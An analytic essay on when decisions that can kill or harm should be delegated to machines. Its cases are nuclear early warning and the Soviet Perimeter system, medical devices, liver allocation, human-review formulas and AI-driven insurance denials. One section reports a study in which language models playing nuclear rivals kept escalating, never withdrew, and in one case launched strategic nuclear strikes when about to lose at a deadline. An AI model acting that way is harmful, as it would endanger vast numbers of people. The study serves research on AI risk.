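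The officer was right, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system produces a false alarm every ten years and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. About 100 of every 101 alarms will then be false, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would almost always be right. The historical record is also biased, because if an officer had believed a false alarm and nuclear war had followed, there might be few people left to study the case.

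Petrov's reasons would also have been fairly easy to program. Software could treat a five-missile attack as implausible and wait for radar. So the incident supports having a second, independent source of information more clearly than it supports having a human. A human may still do better when no programmer foresaw the error, but only if she has something to check the system's output against, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing to check it against.

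### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, to make retaliation certain even if an American first strike killed its leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers, many of whom spoke to the journalist David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* (2009). By their accounts, it worked roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave advance permission to retaliate.
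2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system checked whether its links to the military command still worked.
3. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
4. If the crew went ahead, special rockets took off and transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew.

Perimeter's designers had considered a version without the crew, but the Soviet leadership did not adopt it. The system therefore had a human in the loop, but it is less clear how much the crew would have decided. They would have been underground, cut off from their commanders and dependent on the system's own report that the country was under attack. Their orders were apparently to launch if the conditions held, and outsiders cannot know whether a crew would have felt free to refuse.

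Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter, defended it as a safeguard against hasty decisions. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may feel that he must launch at once or lose the chance. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can switch on the system and wait to see whether the warning is real.

Delegating part of a launch might make nuclear war less likely, which is a serious challenge to the irreversible-harm test. Suppose that leaders face ten serious false alarms in fifty years and would launch on one in every hundred. The chance of an accidental war is then about 10%. If Perimeter made them ten times less likely to launch on each alarm, the chance would fall to about 1%. The system would be worth having unless its own malfunctions added more than about nine percentage points to the risk. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether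 any Soviet leader ever felt calmer because of Perimeter.

AI could also strengthen nuclear threats, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) discuss in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Their earlier experiments suggest that threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. But such a threat only works if the enemy knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich's argument avoids this problem because only the country's own leaders need to know about the system.

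A government can get much of the same reassurance without automating a launch by keeping missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. This may be one reason the United States has less need for a system like Perimeter. But Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, which warned that AI and better sensors could threaten US missile submarines.

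### Everything before the order

Petrov's job was to assess warnings, not to order a launch. The statement by Biden and Xi would not rule out automating that job, because a government could replace him with software and still leave the launch decision to its leader.

Much of the work before a launch order already involves machines. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Su and colleagues describe current and potential uses of AI in warning, targeting and decision support. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, reports that the commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission and helped it to interpret "vast data streams". But AI may not have reached the most sensitive systems.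 In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now.

Leaders depend on this earlier work because they have little time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and detecting it, confirming the warning and briefing the president use up much of that time. Neighbouring countries have even less time, as do crews defending against missiles. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

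Suppose planning software evaluates 40 responses to an attack and shows the president the three it ranks highest, all of which are nuclear strikes. The president makes the final choice, but the software has already excluded the option of waiting for better information. The Arms Control Association warns about such menus of options generated by algorithms, and about automation bias in leaders under stress.

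The test as stated permits automated systems to issue warnings and list options, because neither does vast harm by itself. Extending the test to everything that informs the decision to launch would forbid too much. Humans can't watch the whole planet for missile launches without machines, and AI might have been better than Oko at distinguishing sunlight from missile flames. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think.

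The 2022 promise about "informing" decisions seems to take a middle course, but its requirements are unclear. Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* explains that keeping a human "in the loop" has historically meant that a person verifies and analyses the information from warning systems as well as making the launch decision. A person could not recheck thousands of sensor readings in five minutes, but could compare the software's conclusion with a source the software had not processed, as Petrov did with radar. A commitment to keep such a source would be easier to check than a promise of "human control".

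### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how language models behave when they do make the decisions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to thermonuclear launch. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. Occasionally, the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

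Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever accommodated its opponent or withdrew. Deadlines made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won no open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would launch a strategic nuclear attack when it was about to lose at a deadline. A planning tool that is cautious in tests without a deadline may therefore be less cautious when time is short.

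The study is weak evidence about how a model would behave in a real crisis. Each of those win rates rests on fewer than ten games, and companies have since released newer models. The game also had to have a winner, which may have discouraged the models from backing down. No humans played it, so the results cannot show that people would have been more restrained. Payne says that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. But he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that directly compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

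### Harms that come in small pieces

The irreversible-harm test also gives poor results for smaller harms. If it covers only vast harms, it allows people to delegate decisions that could wrongly kill one person. Without that limit, it could rule out devices such as implanted defibrillators, to which doctors and patients widely delegate irreversible decisions.

A nuclear war could begin with steps that the test permits. A machine might raise the alert level of a country's forces, jam a satellite or disable part of an enemy's command network. People can usually reverse these steps, but they may not be able to reverse the enemy's response. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems.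 That rule is sensible because of what such an attack might provoke, whether or not its direct damage is permanent.

Many small mistakes can also add up to a grave harm. Suppose a tax agency's software wrongly withholds $200 from each of 500,000 families. The agency can repay each family, so no single decision is vast or irreversible. But the families are short $100 million in total, and some may lose their homes before the money arrives.

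A supporter of the test could apply it to the whole program instead of each decision. The tax software would then probably fail it, but so might a spam filter that sorts billions of messages and hides thousands of job offers. To separate the two, the supporter would need to explain when many small decisions count as one action, and the idea of irreversible harm doesn't help with that.

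## Medical devices that act without a doctor

A simpler rule than the irreversible-harm test forbids machines to make any life-and-death decision, even about a single patient. Implanted defibrillators have broken this rule since 1980, when surgeons first gave one to a patient, and hardly anyone objects. Supporters of the rule therefore need an exception that allows these devices but not the machines they worry about, such as autonomous weapons.

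### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient collapses within seconds and usually dies unless an electric shock restores a normal rhythm. A shock doesn't help a heart that has no electrical activity, and it can be dangerous to one that is beating normally, so a defibrillator has to identify the rhythm first.

An automated external defibrillator (AED), the kind found on the walls of stations and offices, reads the heart's electrical signal through two pads on the patient's chest. Its software checks for ventricular fibrillation or rapid ventricular tachycardia, in which the chambers beat too fast to pump properly. According to *Machine Learning Techniques for the Detection of Shockable Rhythms*, the American Heart Association recommends that the software detect more than 90% of the rhythms that need a shock, and withhold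 a shock for more than 95% of those that do not and more than 99% of normal rhythms. These standards allow a higher rate of missed shocks than of needless ones, perhaps because the AED can analyse the rhythm again two minutes later.

Software makers test against these standards with clean recordings, but in a real emergency chest compressions distort the signal. Rescuers usually have to pause every two minutes so that the AED can analyse the rhythm. According to *A Reliable Method for Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, these pauses make the shock less likely to work and the patient less likely to survive. Some newer AEDs start the analysis during compressions. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* examined 3,144 decisions by one such device during the resuscitation of 285 patients. The device recognised 94.9% of the rhythms that needed a shock, and correctly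 withheld a shock for every normal rhythm, 99.7% of flat lines and 99.3% of the other rhythms. All 285 patients had received a shock recommendation at the first analysis, so the figures may not apply to people whose hearts never had a shockable rhythm.

With many AEDs, a bystander makes sure that nobody is touching the patient and then presses a button to deliver the shock. She probably cannot read a heart trace, and the AED will only deliver a shock that its software has advised, so she can only accept or reject that advice, like the driver who is offered a single route. Fully automatic models deliver the shock without anyone pressing a button.

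Even trained staff may add little to an AED's accuracy. Betzer and Lyngby (2016), in *Paediatric out of hospital cardiac arrest*, showed 20 heart rhythms to 14 Danish ambulance workers in an online questionnaire. The workers classified 93% correctly, averaging 6.4 seconds per rhythm, while an AED classified all 20 correctly in 6.7 seconds each. The study was tiny, and the workers may have scored higher because a questionnaire is much calmer than a cardiac arrest.

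An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart continuously, and if the rate stays above a set limit for long enough, it tries to restore a normal rhythm with rapid pacing or a shock. It does this without instructions from anyone, and the patient may be asleep or alone. Sometimes it mistakenly gives a painful shock to a conscious person whose heart is beating fast for a harmless reason. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients, Moss and colleagues (2012) found that programming the devices to treat only rates of at least 200 beats a minute, instead of 170, reduced both mistaken treatments and deaths.

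So doctors made the implants safer by changing the rule the devices follow, without reviewing any shock before it happened. Nobody asks for a human veto because patients would die before a doctor could examine the signal. Cardiologists can still set the limits in advance, read the device's record afterwards, and switch it off if the patient no longer wants it.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

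Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes and can blind them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that systematic screening prevents 95% of vision loss, but there are too few eye specialists, doctors do not always refer patients, and patients do not always go.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software returns a result on the spot. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that no specialist interprets the image.

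The authorisation relied on the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Clinic staff operated the system after a standard training course. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, more detailed images and cross-sectional scans of the same patients' retinas, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded for disease. The software had to detect anyone with more than mild retinopathy, or with swelling at the centre of the retina, in at least one eye.

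The software detected 87.2% of the 198 people who had the disease and missed about 25. It correctly cleared 90.7% of those without the disease. The images were good enough to use for 96.1% of patients. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would needlessly refer about 71 to a specialist and wrongly clear about 30.

A specialist examines the patients the software refers, so a human can correct a false alarm, but nobody rechecks the patients it clears, at least until the next annual screening. The clinic therefore delegates the decision fully only when the result is negative, which is also when a mistake could cause someone to lose their sight.

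The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the results by contract, in place of the clinicians. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. The contract closes at least part of the responsibility gap, because the company has agreed to answer for a wrong result even though none of its employees looked at the patient's eyes. Weapons makers could sign similar contracts, but money is a much better remedy for a late diagnosis than for an unlawful killing.

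The maker reports that more than 1,000 American clinics have installed the system. It has also tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Rival systems, including AEYE-DS, have entered the market. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AEYE-DS in three studies with over 1,200 patients.

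The best argument for these systems may be that patients complete the test. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites the ACCESS randomised trial, in which autonomous screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%. Even an excellent specialist who examines half the patients could easily miss more disease than software that examines all of them and misses 13% of cases.

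### Ranking patients for a liver

The United Kingdom has fewer donated livers than people who need them. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which manages organ donation, had 781 patients on its liver list in 2025. Before 2018 it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and doctors at each centre chose the recipient. Since March 2018 a national algorithm has ranked individual patients for livers from donors whose brain stem has died. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), an adult donor's liver goes through roughly these steps:

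1. Patients in certain priority groups, above all those who will die very soon without a transplant, get the first offers.
2. If none of them takes the liver, the algorithm makes a random choice between two lists. It has a 90% chance of choosing the main list, for chronic liver disease and the commonest liver cancer, and a 10% chance of choosing a list for less common conditions, which ranks patients by waiting time.
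3. On the main list, it calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every patient whose blood group is suitable and whose weight is within 20 kilograms of the donor's. The score uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and six about the donor.
4. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the highest score. The surgeon has 45 minutes to reply and may decline, in which case the next patient gets the offer.

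The score is how much longer the patient would probably live with this liver than without it. The calculation counts only the first five years because the designers lacked longer-term data.

The cap can change who gets a liver. Suppose a woman of 30 would live for two and a half years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a man of 65 would live for nine months without it and 12 years with it. She would gain 27.5 years and he would gain 11.25. But the score counts only the first five years after the operation, so her gain is recorded as 2.5 years and his as 4.25, and he gets the liver.

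Modelling based on patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit found the same pattern. Patients aged 60 or over had a median predicted benefit of 1,317 days, against 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although the two groups were about equally ill on standard measures. The score predicted almost the same survival after a transplant for both groups, close to 1,600 days out of a possible 1,826. The gap came almost entirely from the prediction that younger patients would survive much longer without one. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were, a remark quoted in AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

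The ranking is reasonable in one respect: the man in the example will probably die within a year, while the woman may have time to wait for another liver, in which case both could live. Counting every future year would push older patients down the list, and many of them would die waiting. But waiting can do serious harm that a survival score doesn't measure. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, includes the account of a patient who waited over three years and became too ill to work. PSC Support represents people with a bile duct disease, many of whom are diagnosed in their twenties or thirties.

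The results so far do not settle the argument. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell after the scheme began. Official monitoring over a longer period is less clear. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 10% and 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the change, and between 6% and 12% have in the years since. Even if deaths did fall, that would not show how to weigh a young patient's years against an old patient's urgency.

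An official review in 2025 recommended major changes. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, these included a score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted variable, a tool for calculating scores, and an appeals process. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had earlier co-written a letter criticising the score, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023).

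People can therefore find out how the algorithm ranks patients and change it, as the best version of Moor's rule requires, but they have been slow to change it. PSC Support complains that NHSBT failed for over five years to make changes its advisers had already agreed. The opposite problem arose in September 2019, when an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally altered which liver patients appeared on the list for named offers. Nobody had tested that change, and it lasted eight days.

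### Can an exception save the rule?

Supporters of "no life-and-death decisions by machine" could add an exception based on one of four features that seem to make medical devices acceptable. The features apply unevenly:

| System | Consent | Benefit to the person affected | Clear standard of success | No time for a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External defibrillator | No, the patient is unconscious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
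| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eye screening | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liver score | Only to joining the list | For one patient at another's expense | Only in part | Only for the offer |

*Consent* explains why an implant is acceptable to a patient who has discussed it with a cardiologist. But a person in cardiac arrest cannot consent, so an exception that required actual consent would forbid AEDs. We could presume consent, since most people surely would agree, but that presumption is plausible mainly because the shock is good for the patient. The exception would then rest mostly on benefit.

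An exception for *lack of time* would allow both kinds of defibrillator but not autonomous eye screening, because the photographs could wait a week for a specialist. It would also allow some of the delegations that the rule's supporters most want to prevent. For example, a leader's lack of time after a nuclear warning would be an argument for letting a machine launch the missiles.

Defibrillators and eye screening both have a *clear standard of success*, in Moor's sense. A heart is either in ventricular fibrillation or not, and a retina either has more than mild disease or doesn't, although experts may disagree about borderline cases. We can also check predictions of whether a transplant patient will survive, but the standard for ranking patients is fuzzy, because we can't show from survival figures that the man of 65 should have come before the woman of 30. The exception would also be too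 broad, because it would cover a sufficiently accurate weapon, since there is usually a correct answer to whether someone is an enemy soldier.

An exception based on *benefit to the person affected* works best, as long as it does not allow a machine to force treatment on a competent adult who refuses it. The exception correctly covers defibrillators, which shock people to save their lives, as well as eye screening, which protects the sight of the person screened, and airbags, which protect the people they strike. It correctly excludes a weapon that finds and kills a soldier, because the weapon does not benefit him.

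This exception does not hold for organ allocation. If the man gets the liver, the woman does not, and if she dies waiting, the ranking will have contributed to her death. It would be odd to say that the algorithm affected only him. That she never owned the liver matters little, because the rule covers decisions about who lives and dies, and choosing who gets a liver is such a decision.

A defender could reply that everyone on the list benefits from a scheme that saves more lives overall, even if some people miss out on a particular liver. This would be a strong argument if patients had to choose a scheme before they knew their age or illness. But a 30-year-old already knows her age and that the present score favours people twice as old, so she can reasonably deny that it benefits her. The argument would also justify using almost any machine that sacrificed a few people for a large enough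 gain to the rest.

A doctor who chose between the man and the woman would face the same conflict, and might favour patients from her own hospital, so the defender would not avoid the problem by saying that people should rank the patients. Centres still choose who receives livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped, and the charity PSC Support says this discretion has helped doctors find organs for patients whom the score disadvantages. It wants the discretion to continue until a reformed scheme has been shown to work. But it asks NHSBT for a simpler and more open score, with appeals, rather than an end to scoring.

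The exception therefore forbids a delegation that even critics of that delegation want to keep and improve. Other scarce resources raise the same problem. If software sends the nearest ambulance to one caller, the next caller may wait longer, but hardly anyone thinks a person must make every such choice.

### When a veto helps

Another compromise is to let the machine decide but give a human a veto. That person can catch the machine's mistakes, but can also reverse its correct decisions.

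Suppose that the machine is right in a share *p* of cases and that someone reviews every output. She corrects a share *f* of its errors and wrongly reverses a share *r* of its correct outputs. Review then turns (1 − *p*)*f* of all cases from wrong to right, and *pr* from right to wrong. The accuracy after review is:

*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* − *pr*

Review therefore improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*f* is greater than *pr*.

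If the machine is right 95% of the time, it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer who corrects 40% of them fixes 20. If she also reverses 10% of the 950 correct outputs, she introduces 95 errors, and accuracy falls to 87.5%. To break even, she could reverse only about 2.1% of the correct outputs. If the machine were right 99% of the time and she still corrected 40% of its errors, the limit would be about 0.4%. As the machine improves, a reviewer of the same ability has to be much more careful about overruling it. Moor's imagined cars, which crash far more often when people take over, are an extreme case.

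The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they aren't. If each error the reviewer corrected would have done five times as much harm as each one she introduced, her 20 corrections would count as much as 100 of her mistakes, and the review would be slightly worthwhile. This could justify having a specialist check the retinas that the software clears, because a missed disease can lead to blindness, while a needless referral takes up an afternoon. A reviewer who approves every decision the software makes has an *f* and an *r* of zero, so she does neither harm nor good. Critics say some doctors who review claims for insurers approve everything in this way.

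Reviewing only the doubtful cases can also help. Suppose the same machine marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and 30 of those are wrong. The same reviewer would correct 12 errors and introduce seven, raising overall accuracy from 95% to 95.5%. An appeals process can work this way, because people appeal the cases they have some reason to doubt. In the United States, transplant programmes can request an exception for a patient whose automatically calculated liver score seems wrong. A board of transplant doctors and surgeons from around the country considers these requests, according to UNOS's *Review of National Liver Review Board NLRB Diagnoses*.

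British surgeons can already refuse individual livers, and they often do. Excluding the first wave of COVID-19, NHSBT counted 4,910 livers that reached the stage of offers to ordinary adult patients. Surgeons accepted and transplanted 2,598 of these (53%) for a patient the algorithm had named. Many refusals are probably sensible, because the surgeon has information about the organ's and the patient's condition that day that the score doesn't include.

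A surgeon may accept a named offer only for the patient named. She can refuse a liver offered to a 65-year-old man, but she cannot give it to a 30-year-old woman instead. This rule prevents doctors from favouring their own patients, but it also means that their power to refuse cannot correct the fault that critics find in the score. A patient whom the algorithm never selects has no offer for anyone to review, so she needs a way to appeal.

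### Doctors working with AI

Experiments suggest that adding a human to a good machine often makes the results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the human alone when the human was the stronger performer, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. This fits the formula, because a person checking a strong machine has few errors to correct and many correct answers to change by mistake.

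Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. So a hospital that compares its doctors with and without AI could see a real improvement without learning that the AI would have done better by itself. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, much as an AED identifies the rhythm while the bystander keeps people clear, but that finding is only a correlation. AI agents also did most of the update's searching and data extraction, with small human checks, and the experiments varied so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic.

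Colonoscopy is one of the few areas with evidence about how doctors' skills change over time. Software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination, and the doctor decides what to remove. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that randomised trials have consistently found more adenomas, the polyps that can become cancerous, when doctors use the software. It also cites a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may expose patients to extra procedures without preventing any cancer.

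A Polish study in 2025 raised the possibility that using AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is large for such a short period, but the researchers did not assign anyone at random, so differences in the patients or the season could explain part of it.

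A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no sign that the doctors had gained or lost skill.

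The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Norwegian data for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish result. Training with AI early on may also have a different effect from relying on it later. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures when they worked independently, though the study included only six doctors.

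If routine use erodes skill, a veto will become less valuable the longer a hospital relies on the machine, because *f* will fall while the machine's accuracy stays the same. The hospital could keep its doctors in practice by having them do some examinations without AI. But in Norway the inexperienced doctors found fewer polyps when they worked without it, so some patients might get a worse examination to keep the human check useful for others.

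## Insurance denials and the requirement of human review

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer can deny it on medical grounds. This applies the human-review test to denials, while still allowing insurers to use software to flag doubtful claims. Patients are suing two of the country's largest insurers, alleging that the doctors' review had become a formality.

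### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. Cigna had drawn up a list of the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, the doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

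Former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found in his favour.

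Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PXDX to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. However, an unexpected bill may well lead a patient to skip the next test.

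The cost of review used to protect patients. Former executives said that refusing a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor had to look at it. It was therefore cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims without asking questions. PXDX removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a doctor had to read each file, many of those refusals would cost more than they saved. Requiring proper review would therefore catch mistakes and also lead insurers to stop issuing many small refusals, including some justified ones.

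The patients are suing Cigna in a federal court in California. On 30 October, they asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026) in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient leaving hospital for a nursing facility will need to stay there by comparing her with a database of about six million other patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered blog post critical of insurers, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and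 his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The company denies this. In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group's lawyers say that its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, who decides from the patient's own clinical information without relying on nH Predict. The lawyers say the tool is meant to help families and staff plan for the patient's discharge.

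But the lawyers also say that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of the next review. Coordinators have the final say over the schedule, but the tool can still influence who loses coverage without refusing anyone. Suppose it predicts 17 days for a patient who will need 30. If her coordinator schedules a review for day 17, a doctor may consider stopping payment when nobody would otherwise have raised the question. The blog post also says that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, the coordinators had a strong reason to treat the prediction as an instruction.

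The plaintiffs based the widely quoted "90% error rate" for nH Predict on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and those patients probably had unusually strong cases. Reversal rates for private Medicare plans as a whole also come only from appealed refusals. In 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment). Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least about 10% of all refusals were wrong, but we can't tell how many of the unchallenged 88% were also wrong.

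A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software tool nH Predict in 2019. The software may have contributed to the increase, but UnitedHealth adopted both at once, so the increase alone can't be used to isolate the software's effect.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims depend on UnitedHealth's own policy documents, in which the company promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Without that promise, the patients might have had no case left. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over a wide range of records. According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, these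 include documents analysing nH Predict, as well as reviewers' pay and performance records, which may show whether staff felt free to disagree with the tool.

In the latest dispute, the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance because UnitedHealth did not provide the human decisions it had promised. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) opposed the company's late attempt to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September the court allowed the change and gave the patients until 14 October to name their experts. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. The court's ruling does not decide whether nH Predict took the doctors' place.

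### May a machine grant but not refuse?

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, is more specific than most states' rules. It bars insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds would clearly break this rule. But the Act probably doesn't apply to private Medicare plans such as Lokken's, because federal law overrides most state regulation of them.

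Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, adopted a similar division in a trial called WISeR, which began in January 2026. The trial covers the government-run part of Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help assess requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare suspects doctors overuse, including skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. The trial is a significant change because this part of Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. It handled fewer than 400,000 requests in 2023, while Medicare's private plans handled nearly 50 million.

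Both schemes suggest a simple test: a machine may grant a request but not refuse one. It makes sense to treat the two differently because an approval follows the judgment of a doctor who has already decided that the patient needs the treatment, while a refusal overrides that judgment. A wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, but the insurer chose the software and can have it corrected, whereas a wrong refusal harms a patient who had no say in that choice. A wrong approval can also harm a patient by leading to an unnecessary operation, but the doctor who recommended the operation would share the blame.

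These reasons depend on software sometimes refusing necessary care. If it never did, its refusals would do patients very little harm. Even while software makes mistakes, the test works poorly when an approval arrives late.

Suppose an insurer's software immediately approves 700 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 300 to doctors, who can review 20 a day. The last patients wait 15 working days. If the doctors eventually approve 250 of the 300, those 250 people have waited for care they were entitled to, some of them for three weeks, although the software refused nobody. California's ban on delay seems to cover this case, but read literally it would also stop software from referring anyone to a doctor, because any referral takes longer than an automatic approval. A better rule would set a deadline and treat the request as approved if no doctor had refused it by then. A shortage of doctors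 would then hurt the insurer rather than the patient.

The ban on modifying care deals with another loophole. If a doctor asks for 30 days in a nursing facility and the software approves 14, the insurer can call this an approval, even though the patient sees it as a refusal of 16 days. The Act uses the doctor's request as the baseline, so only a professional may reduce the requested care on medical grounds.

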